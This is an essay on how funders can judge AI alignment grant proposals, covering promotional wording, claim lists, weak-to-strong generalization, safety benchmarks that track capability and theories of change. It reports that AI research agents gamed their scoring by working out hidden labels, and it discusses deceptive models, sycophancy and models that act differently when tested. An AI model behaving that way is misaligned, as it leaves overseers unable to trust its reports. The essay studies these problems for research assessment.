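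Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a 20 per cent success rate, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.375, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.375/1.375, or about 27 per cent.

| Promotional words in a 5,000-word proposal | Chance of funding |
|---|---|
| 50 (average) | 20% |
| 70 (one standard deviation more) | about 23% |
| 100 (one percentage point more) | about 27% |

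Before any adjustment, funded NIH proposals averaged 0.93 per cent promotional words and rejected ones 0.89 per cent, a difference of only two words in 5,000.

Peng and colleagues found a similar result for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, with 46 per cent higher odds for each extra percentage point. Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), a business school's article about the research, misreported this as a 46 per cent increase in the "likelihood of funding success". At the foundation's success rate of 16.8 per cent, the likelihood would rise by about 35 per cent, to 23 per cent.

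Peng and colleagues also found more promotional language in the more innovative proposals. They scored innovativeness by how rarely earlier papers had cited the same journals together as the proposal did. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, against a median of about 8. A funder who rejected proposals for their promotional language might therefore reject some of the most original ones. Qiu and colleagues found that the youngest applicants to Novo Nordisk used about 50 per cent more promotional language than the oldest, so such a rule would hurt them most.

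The score has limits. Unusual references can come from a new idea or from a long, scattered reading list, and an original proposal can still have no chance of delivering what it promises. Peng and colleagues also report that praise predicted publication in journals with higher impact factors, but this doesn't show that applicants achieved the promised results.

It is also unclear why praise correlates with funding. Reviewers may like confident prose. Applicants may also write more warmly about better ideas, in which case reviewers would have funded a plain version too. Some applicants may have had help from a good grants office, which would improve the work plan as well as the wording. The originality of an idea is probably not the whole explanation, because the innovativeness score did not predict funding in the Novo Nordisk data. Statistical controls cannot settle the question, since nobody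 has a full measure of how good an idea was when the reviewers read it.

Peng and colleagues tried to find the cause by replacing promotional words with neutral synonyms and having a language model rate the sentences again. When every such word was replaced, more than 80 per cent of proposals became less positive. This result is almost true by definition, and no reviewers took part. Some of the wording was also unnatural, as when "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation". A better test would randomly assign reviewers the same proposals with or without the praise, and a funder could run one cheaply. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, has already endorsed promotional language without such a test. When Kellogg Insight asked him whether scientists should deliberately use more of it for innovative work, he answered, "I would say yes." If everyone did so, praise would no longer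 make any applicant stand out.

### Praise from a chatbot

The Novo Nordisk applications date from 2015 to 2022, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. An applicant can now ask a chatbot to add praise to a weak idea or remove it from a strong one, so any link between praise and originality may no longer hold.

Applicants are using AI to write proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, estimated AI involvement from word patterns in about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF proposals from two universities and 131,000 public awards, and found that it rose sharply from 2023. The study also compared proposals by the same researcher that differed in AI involvement. At the NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those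 at the 25th. There was no clear difference at the NSF. The more AI-assisted proposals were also closer to what each agency had funded the year before. Rewording alone does not seem to explain this, because old abstracts stayed about as distinctive after an AI model rewrote them. But researchers may use AI mainly for their safer projects, and Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these differences.

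Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), although Science|Business notes that AI is not the only reason for the rise. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that coherent work plans and plausible technical narratives used to show serious preparation, and that reviewers will keep rewarding them even after they become easy to produce. This is a bigger problem for an audit than extra adjectives, because a chatbot can write a fluent bridging argument for a team that has never thought about one.

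Trying to detect AI-written text is unlikely to help. The NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, but the usual evidence of AI use is a set of words that chatbots overuse, and those words change. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 such words and phrases in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their rate of use rose by 52 per cent at the NSF, 27 per cent at the NIH and 54 per cent at UKRI. It has since fallen well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but is still rising at the NIH. The declines may mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models have dropped these words, or that applicants have learned to remove them. A researcher who used AI to fix their English may also have a sound project.

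### Listing the claims

A funder can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the style and listing what the proposal claims. The 139 words are all adjectives, so the studies of praise did not count verbs such as "solve" and "guarantee". Millar and colleagues (2023) summarise related work in which NIH applicants also came to use "demonstrate" and "establish" more, and "possibly" and "perhaps" less.

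Suppose the team with the lie-detecting probe submits this abstract:

> "Deceptive AI is an urgent threat. In groundbreaking pilot work, our novel probe detected deception in language models with 90% accuracy. Building on these exciting results, we will develop a robust, scalable probe and test it on three larger open-weight models by December 2027. The project will contribute to detecting deception in frontier systems. By solving deception, it removes the key obstacle to safe superintelligence."

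The funder first uses the deletion test to strike out praise, such as "urgent", "groundbreaking", "novel" and "exciting". "Robust" and "scalable" stay because they make a claim about the probe, although the team still has to say what the probe should withstand and how large a model it should work on. "Key" also stays, because without it the proposal would claim only to remove one obstacle among many.

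Next, the funder lists each claim about the project with its verb, tense, scope and date.

| Claim | Verb and tense | Scope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe detected deception with 90% accuracy | "detected", past | "language models" | already done |
| The team will develop a robust, scalable probe | "will develop", future | not stated | December 2027 |
| The team will test it on larger models | "will test", future | three models that anyone can download | December 2027 |
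| The project will contribute to detecting deception in frontier systems | "will contribute", future | the most capable current systems | none |
| The project solves deception | "solving", no tense | all deception by any system | none |
| The project removes the key obstacle to safe superintelligence | "removes", present | systems that do not exist yet | none |

The funder then compares the first row with the pilot. In the pilot, the probe caught nine in ten of the false answers that the team had trained one small model to give. The abstract uses the much broader phrase "deception in language models". "90% accuracy" also differs from the pilot result, because accuracy depends partly on how often the probe wrongly flags true answers, and the pitch included no figure for that.

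Finally, the funder marks the change from "contribute to" to "solving" between the fourth and fifth rows. It is easy to miss because "By solving deception" only opens a sentence about something else, so the abstract never states outright that the project will solve deception. The last date appears just before this change, and the final claim is in the present tense although it is the least certain. Of the claims about future work, only the tests on three models are definite enough for the funder to check in 2028.

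Nobody seems to have tested whether funders who make such lists choose better projects, but making one for a single abstract takes little time. The funder should send the list to the team for correction before deciding anything. If the team changes "solving deception" to "detecting some kinds of deception", the funder can judge the project by the new wording and should not hold the first draft against the team. If the team keeps "solving", it has to explain how tests on three models would show that deception had been solved.

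## Judging whether a solvable subproblem bears on the whole problem

A list of claims lets a funder see how far the work is from what the team promises. The bridging argument has to explain how the work would lead to the promised result, and the funder needs a way to examine that argument that doesn't depend on how well the team writes.

### What makes a problem doable

In the 1987 study *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that scientists make problems solvable by fitting work together at three levels. The experiment must consist of tasks that somebody can carry out. The laboratory must have the people, equipment and money for the experiment. In the wider world, funders, journals and colleagues must want the result. Fujimura called this fit "alignment", a use of the word unrelated to AI alignment.

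Laboratories can sometimes adopt a question that already comes with a method and an audience. Fujimura (1988) describes one such package, which combined the oncogene theory of cancer with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it.

A doable problem can also be important. Research on oncogenes, for example, eventually led to cancer drugs. But in Fujimura's account, importance matters only through what other people want, so a problem can be doable because it suits everyone's equipment and budget.

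Alignment researchers feel the same pull towards convenient problems. Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, estimated that better software could make his experiments on toy models three to five times as fast. After the research moved to real models, he estimated a likely speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. Training runs had gone from under an hour to more than three hours, and the results were harder to score. A team that stays with toy models will therefore have more to show at the end of a one-year grant.

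### The streetlight charge

The streetlight effect is the habit of choosing questions because they are easy to study. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a version of this charge in his 2022 essay *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He expects AI systems to gain many of their abilities by routes other than the training their developers supervise, much as people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. At some point, which he calls the "sharp left turn", the abilities would grow quickly and carry over to new situations, but the good behaviour developers had trained in would not carry over. If he is right, a method could pass every test researchers run before the turn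 and fail after it.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) tries to explain why so many researchers would work on the wrong thing. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets some small results, and funders keep paying him because they can see those results, even though they cannot tell whether his work makes anyone safer. If this happens often enough, most of the field will work on easy problems, whether or not those are the valuable ones.

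Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard version of her problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, for example by saying that working on the easier version will make useful progress.

The story of Alice and Bob is more useful to a funder than the story of Carol, because it doesn't assume that anyone is foolish or dishonest, and a funder can look for the pattern in its own grant renewals. The story of Carol is nearly impossible to test. Wentworth writes that someone who is argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, so by that account a good reason for doing easier work looks just like an excuse. Wentworth also assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

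In 2026 Braun complained more mildly that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition", and praised people who had taken risks on directions that did not work out. Others in the discussion mostly agreed about jobs, since AI companies pay far more and steer people towards the companies' current problems, but they disagreed about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at high-assurance safety. That is more than most funders in the field spend in total, but only 4 to 10 per cent of Coefficient's annual AI safety giving, depending on which year's total is used. Braun replied that he was not blaming grantmakers, because ambitious proposals rarely have short-term milestones and are very hard to evaluate.

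### The case for easier problems

Researchers whose plans Soares criticised replied that he had not stated the hard part clearly enough for anyone to work on. They prefer to find the hardest difficulty they can describe concretely, propose a method, and look for a case in which the method fails. A concrete description need not be mathematical, but it must let a critic give examples of the difficulty, point to where it would appear in a particular plan, and change their mind if it does not appear there. Several of the researchers also thought a sharp left turn unlikely.

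Wentworth answered that the hard part may be finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem, in which case working only on concrete difficulties guarantees failure. This is a fair objection, but someone who follows it could spend years trying to formalise a difficulty that doesn't exist, and a funder would have no way to notice.

A different defence is that incremental work builds tools. Narrow questions give quick feedback, which new researchers especially need, and many other teams can use a measure that one team builds. When users of the forum LessWrong reviewed Wentworth's post about a year later, one argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. If two problems matter about equally and only one can be solved this year, it makes sense to start with that one. Another reviewer found the post insightful but thought that good alignment research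 can also come from following well-developed curiosity, without aiming at one big problem.

Researchers can defend almost any subproblem by saying the work will produce a useful tool, so a funder should ask who will use the tool and for what. The name of a team that is waiting for it is a much stronger answer than a statement that other researchers may find it helpful.

The most ambitious defence is that people only have to get safely to AI systems that can do alignment research, and those systems can then work out how to align a superintelligence. Cirstea argues that automated safety research already has stronger published results than automated research on making AI more capable, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power. Wentworth lists this plan among Carol's rationalisations. The plan is substantive, but it gives people a different problem to solve, because they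 still have to distinguish good alignment research by an AI from research that only looks good.

### The dispute over the whole problem

Some of this disagreement is about what the whole problem is, rather than the quality of anyone's experiments. Soares thinks the problem is to make good behaviour survive a sudden jump in ability, while someone who plans to hand the research over to AIs needs to make those AIs trustworthy enough that people can use their results. A method that works only on systems slightly more capable than their supervisors would be a large step towards the second goal but might contribute nothing to the first.

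Suppose a method has a 10 per cent chance of helping if AI improves gradually under supervision, and no chance if Soares is right. One of the researchers he criticised gave Soares's view about a 20 per cent chance of being right, which makes the method's overall chance of helping 8 per cent. For someone who gives Soares's view a 95 per cent chance, the method's overall chance is 0.5 per cent. These two people could agree about every result in the proposal and still differ by a factor of 16 on what the grant is worth. More experiments of the same kind would not resolve this, because the two disagree about what future AI will be like.

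The funder should add its own probabilities to its statement of the whole problem before asking outsiders about a proposal. Otherwise it may mistake a disagreement about the future for one about the team.

### Five questions about the bridging argument

A funder cannot find out whether a researcher flinched from a hard problem, but it can ask about the argument that connects the easier problem to the hard one:

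1. **What simplification makes the subproblem solvable?** The team with the lie-detecting probe planted the lies, so it knows which answers are false.
2. **Does the method depend on the simplification?** If the team trained the probe on planted lies, it may have learned to recognise the planting.
3. **Is there a planned experiment that removes it?** A proposal should name the experiment, its date and the result that would count against the method. "Future work" is not a plan.
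4. **Would several approaches need the answer?** A result that many different plans depend on is worth having even if the team's own plan turns out to be wrong.
5. **Does the measure of progress merely track general capability?** If the probe does better on larger models because they represent everything more clearly, its score would have risen without the grant.

A "no" need not disqualify a proposal. Every experiment simplifies something, and researchers early in a project may not yet know how to remove its main simplification. A longer chain of assumptions needs a review of each assumption, but these questions are quick enough to use on a small grant. The last question requires data from many models, and researchers have already collected some.

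### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

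| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | conversation that people like | 0.79 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 0.78 |
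| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA measures capability as much as the capability tests do. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by "safetywashing".

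The negative correlations with capability are perhaps the most useful to a funder. More capable models were more sycophantic, so nobody should expect this problem to go away as models improve. Ren and colleagues also found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and they recommend that new benchmarks report the correlation.

There are good objections to using these numbers as a filter. Ren and colleagues count correlations up to 0.4 as "low", but with only 26 models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. Many of the models also come from the same few families. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. A high correlation among 2024 models may not last either, because the central worry about superhuman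 AI is that good behaviour will stop improving with ability.

The same score can also mean different things in different comparisons. The Brier score measures how close a model's stated probabilities are to actual outcomes. Across language models, it correlated with accuracy at 0.955, so a better Brier score mostly indicates a more accurate model. But when researchers compare two techniques on a single model, the score may isolate how well each technique calibrates the model's confidence. A funder should therefore look at the comparison a team plans to make as well as the benchmark. For example, GPQA is a capability test, but a team could use its questions to see whether a new method helps non-experts catch a model's mistakes.

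### A worked example: weak-to-strong generalization

People who supervise a superhuman model will sometimes give it wrong feedback because they cannot follow what it is doing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies a version of this problem that researchers can test now, in which a small model supervises a large one. The paper came from the OpenAI team whose goal was to align superhuman AI.

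The experiment needs three models. The researchers train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, with some mistakes. They train a large model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for what the student could achieve. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

> gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

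If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.4. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, recovers 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%, and it rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident answers. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

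The argument connecting the subproblem to the whole problem is that a strong model has already learned what its supervisors want, so they only have to elicit that knowledge. If a weak model's supervision can elicit it from a strong model, human supervision may be able to elicit it from a superhuman one.

Burns and colleagues listed the main simplifications themselves. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students were also trained on human text that probably contained answers to many of the tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not be written down anywhere. More generally, human mistakes may differ from small models' mistakes. OpenAI likewise presented the method as "a proof of concept with important limitations".

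Two other simplifications matter at least as much. The supervisor had learned from the same kind of data it later labeled. Burns and colleagues also had the correct answers and used them many times while developing their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that development.

Weak-to-strong training depends on the student not copying its supervisor's mistakes, and the evidence on this is worrying. Burns and colleagues trained students to imitate their supervisors, yet larger students agreed with the supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. That helped the method in their experiments, but a model with long practice at predicting people might copy human mistakes. More training could also lead to copying, since a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly given unlimited examples. *An Active-Bottleneck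 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, students on language tasks recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers than they did at the end of training. Nobody could choose the stopping point this way for a superhuman model on questions people cannot answer.

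The evidence about what the student has read is more encouraging. In a small vision experiment, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model whose earlier training used no labels, and the student did much better than its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of saved versions of language models from different points in their initial training. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded after a fairly sharp transition. The effect therefore needs that training, but the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from general knowledge and how much from answers the model had already read.

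The original experiment relied on familiar data, and its result often failed to carry over to unfamiliar data. In a later study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor. This was a serious gap in the original experiment, because people supervising a superhuman system would often face unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues partly repaired it by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each, which improved results on unfamiliar data by more than 30 per cent over the alternatives.

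A wide gap in ability may also be a problem. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different training method, gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. On the theoretical side, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its mathematical framework, training on weak labels does not lead to the correct answer, no matter how much data is added.

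Burns and colleagues did well at proposing experiments that remove their simplifications. They suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, moving to complicated written tasks, and checking whether a reward model trained on weak labels holds up when another model is optimized to exploit it. They gave no dates, but a paper doesn't need them as much as a grant proposal does.

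Other teams did reuse the set-up, which supports the view that incremental work builds tools. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download and found the basic effect on all 21 informative datasets. Most of its attempted improvements failed. The extra confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence that it usually helps. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns when to rely on the weak teacher and presents its results as nearly lossless.

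*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine AI agents. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a chat dataset. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's summary of the same study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

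Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' "most effective", but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78. Nobody reports having tried the method that scored 0.97 at production scale, so this result doesn't show whether that method would work there.

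All of these experiments still had correct answers to score against. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these tricks but had predicted none of them. EleutherAI points out that even if a model does generalise as its supervisors hoped, they need something more reliable than ordinary human judgement to confirm it. A good next grant would fund a test in which a team chooses its method and stopping point on unfamiliar data without access to correct answers, and an outsider scores the result once.

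One test of a subproblem is whether several approaches need its answer. Anyone who plans to train AI on human judgements that may be wrong needs an answer to a problem like this one, whether the aim is an honest chatbot, a safety classifier or an automated researcher. Anthropic chose the problem partly because better methods might help to train automated researchers on questions with no clear score. A plan to contain an untrusted system needs the answer much less. The answer would also lose much of its value in Soares's sharp left turn, because the abilities that matter would arise outside the supervised training.

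**Whether the measure tracks capability.** The recovered gap tracks capability less closely than most of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied. It compares a student with a ceiling from the same large model, so a bigger model does not automatically score higher. As students grew, the recovered gap rose on language tasks, fell on chess and stayed low for chatbot preferences.

The largest models could do many of the language tasks from a prompt with five correct examples, so a good score may mean that the student barely needed supervision. A funder should ask for a comparison with the same model working without a weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues included this comparison, using a carefully tuned prompt.

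These answers would justify funding more work on weak-to-strong generalization, especially on unfamiliar data and when correct answers are unavailable, but not a claim that the method will align superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues never made that claim, and wrote that solving the whole problem would need "qualitatively new techniques".

### When an AI can supply the proof

Some alignment subproblems are mathematical. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a strong model can learn a task from a weak supervisor while keeping its other abilities. The theorem covers two-layer networks whose existing knowledge has a particular tidy structure, and the supporting experiments used synthetic data.

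A few years ago, a funder could also learn something about a team's ability from its proof of a hard theorem. Suppose good teams prove their planned theorem 60 per cent of the time and poor teams 20 per cent. A proof then triples the odds that a team is good. AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, and if their help raises the two rates to 90 and 85 per cent, a proof raises those odds by only about 6 per cent. A team can also try a hundred versions of its assumptions and publish the one for which the AI finds a proof. A funder can limit this by asking the team to write down the theorem and its assumptions in advance, and to report any later changes.

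Some research plans become more promising when proofs take little human effort. A plan that needs thousands of checked proofs about a real system was hopeless when people had to write each one, but it may now be feasible. Researchers can also try to prove the same theorem for three layers, or without the simplifying structure, and quickly learn where it fails.

A proof does not show whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. Yao and colleagues, for example, proved that a student can beat its supervisor if its initial training has already brought it close enough to the right direction. In their worked cases, the proof guarantees this only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of that direction, but in simulations the student succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. They then tested whether the predicted transition appeared in real language models. A funder considering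 an extension of Awano and Suzuki's theorem could first pay someone to measure whether current models have the structure it assumes.

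## Reviewing a theory of change link by link

Many bridging arguments have several steps, and a proposal can defend one of them well while skipping the rest. To find the gaps, a funder can ask for a theory of change, which is a written chain of steps and assumptions from the funded activities to the intended outcome. The funder can then check each link separately.

### From job training to research grants

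The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes. Carol Weiss suggested it in a 1972 book and developed it over the following decades. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) gives the example of a programme that teaches job skills to disadvantaged young people. For it to work, they have to hear about it, sign up, attend, learn something, look for work, get hired and stay in the job. An evaluator who only counts how many have jobs at the end cannot tell which step failed. If the trainees learned everything but there were no jobs nearby, better teaching won't help.

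An evaluator can sometimes stop partway along the chain. Weiss points out that evaluators of programmes for smokers don't go on to measure the health benefits of quitting, because earlier research has established them. No link in alignment is as well established, so a funder who stops at a result on present models is taking the rest of the chain on trust.

John Mayne turned the idea into a procedure called contribution analysis, which Itad's *CDC Brief contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2019) traces to his work on Canadian public programmes. He meant it for cases where nobody can run an experiment. In Mayne's 2008 guide for ILAC, *Contribution Analysis*, the evaluator writes down the theory of change and its risks, gathers the existing evidence, looks for weak links, collects more evidence on them and revises the account. The evaluator can credit a programme with a result if the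 theory is plausible, the activities took place, the expected steps followed and other causes have been accounted for. Before making a grant, a funder can check only whether the theory is plausible, because the funded work hasn't started.

### Writing the chain

For a research proposal, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write the final outcome in one sentence.
2. Work backwards to the grant, asking each time what would have to happen just before.
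3. State the assumption behind each link.
4. Record the evidence for it, and write "none" where there is none.
5. Name who is working on the link.
6. Say what observation would break it.

Working backwards helps because a team that starts from its own project tends to think of what the project could lead to, and may never notice what else the outcome depends on. The last step addresses Weiss's worry about her own method, which was that a theory can fit almost any data if it doesn't specify what it rules out.

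For the invented lie-detecting probe, the chain might look like this, with the final outcome at the top:

| Link | Assumption | Evidence | Who is working on it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe exposes a superhuman system's lies in time to prevent a disaster | The system can't hide its lies from the probe or do harm without lying | None | Nobody named | A present model learns to lie without setting off the probe |
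| The probe catches lies that nobody planted | Planted and unplanted lies look alike inside a model | None | Nobody named | The probe misses most unprompted lies in another team's model |
| The probe catches planted lies in three larger models | Larger models represent falsehoods much as the small one does | Pilot on one small model | The team | Detection falls to the level of guessing |
| The team builds and tests the probe by December 2027 | The team has enough staff and computing power | The team finished its pilot | The team | No test results by the deadline |

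The grant would pay for the bottom two rows. No single grant could pay for the whole chain, so this isn't a reason to refuse it, but the promise can't come true unless someone works on the other two rows. A $20,000 trial on unplanted lies, like the one in the base-rate example, would be a start.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose a reviewer starts at the bottom of the table and gives the four links probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each on the assumption that the links below it have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is their product:

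> 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0162, or about 1.6 per cent

If better engineering raised the chance of catching planted lies in larger models from 0.6 to 0.9, the total would rise to 2.4 per cent. If other research raised the chance of success with a superhuman system from 0.1 to 0.2, the total would rise to 3.2 per cent. The smaller increase raises the total more because it doubles one of the factors, while the larger one multiplies a factor by only 1.5. The funder also has to consider how hard each improvement would be, since a team may know how to get from 0.6 to 0.9 in a year while nobody may know how to get from 0.1 to 0.2.

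An overall probability of 1.6 per cent may still justify a grant if the disaster it aims to prevent is bad enough. The calculation is more useful for comparing projects and finding weak links than for setting a minimum probability for funding, and it can mislead in several ways.

Multiplying the links' probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. Suppose the reviewer estimated them separately, and there is an even chance that all lies leave a similar trace inside a model. If they do, the probe has a 60 per cent chance of catching unplanted lies and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with a superhuman system. If they don't, it will do neither. The averages are 30 and 10 per cent, as in the reviewer's list, and multiplying them gives 3 per cent. But the chance of both successes is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, so the reviewer would have put the whole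 chain at half its true probability.

Dependence between links can also mean that improving one weakens another. The team might get from 0.6 to 0.9 on planted lies by training the probe on many more of them, which could make it worse at recognising other kinds. If the chance of catching unplanted lies fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would be 1.6 per cent, the same as before the improvement.

**Several routes.** Weiss observes that a counselling programme might help a young woman through emotional support, practical information, a good example or a referral to someone else. Research can also help in more than one way. Even if the probe fails, another group might use the team's test questions to build a better detector. If that route had a 3 per cent chance of preventing the disaster, independently of the first, the chance that at least one route works would be about 4.6 per cent. A reviewer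 who multiplies probabilities along a single chain will undervalue work that many people could use.

A total of "1.6 per cent" looks much more exact than it is, because nobody can distinguish a 10 per cent chance of controlling a superhuman system from a 5 per cent chance by looking at a pilot study. Suppose the reviewer would accept anything from 0.8 to 0.95 for the first link, 0.4 to 0.8 for the second, 0.1 to 0.5 for the third and 0.01 to 0.3 for the last. Multiplying these gives a total between 0.03 and 11 per cent, although the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

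The overall probability also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the chain. If a link with a probability of 0.3 is split into three parts, their probabilities should still multiply to 0.3, which means about 0.67 each if they are equal. A reviewer who feels unsure and writes 0.5 for each part gets 0.125 instead. To catch this error, the reviewer can also estimate the chain as a whole, using a base rate where there is one, and investigate if the two estimates are far apart.

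### How the Alignment Project used theories of change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other funders. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff to refine their theory of change, work plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the revised proposals, and 60 won funding. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then, the coalition had £27 million available.

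About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came before anybody revised a theory of change with staff. For most applicants, the decision depended on a short form with up to 500 words on the problem and another 500 on deliverables and timing.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for that first stage: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that an application must pass all five. None mentions a theory of change. The closest is "actionable", which includes "pathways for impact", but its examples are about sharing and applying the findings. An applicant could satisfy it with a good publication plan and never explain why the findings would matter for a more capable system.

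The relevance criterion partly makes up for this. Applicants had to explain how their work would advance AISI's published research priorities, so AISI was in effect responsible for the links from those priorities to safe AI. This seems sensible, because a mathematician new to the field would struggle to write that part. But if AISI chose the wrong priorities, all 60 projects could meet their own goals without helping much.

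Less is public about the second stage. AISI gave shortlisted applicants a proposal template through its funding portal but left it out of the public guidance. Other funders in the coalition could also score applications by their own criteria. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI kept the staff member who had helped an applicant off the final panel. This is a good rule, but a panel reading a polished theory of change still can't tell whether the applicant or the adviser did the thinking. Keeping the first draft alongside the final one would help the panel judge this.

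Even a short project summary can give a reviewer useful questions to ask. AISI describes a project in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. They hope that it will work at a useful scale, that its results will be more predictable, and that researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The project is testing whether the optimiser scales and will examine whether it can be used for steering. But the steering link seems to assume that the aligned solution is usually the more complex one. A reviewer could ask why, and what the team would do if a misaligned model turned out to be just as complex.

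Mayne's guide also suggests separating what a team controls from what it can only influence. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) describes an Alignment Project grant for studying models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The team promises benchmarks, probing methods and code, and controls whether those appear. It has some influence over whether other researchers use them, and much less over whether these outputs "mitigate current and future risks of deviant AI models", which the description promises just as confidently.

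AISI doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of the 60 projects. It may be too early, since the recommended project length was 6 to 24 months. AISI said in February that the next round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

### What other alignment funders ask for

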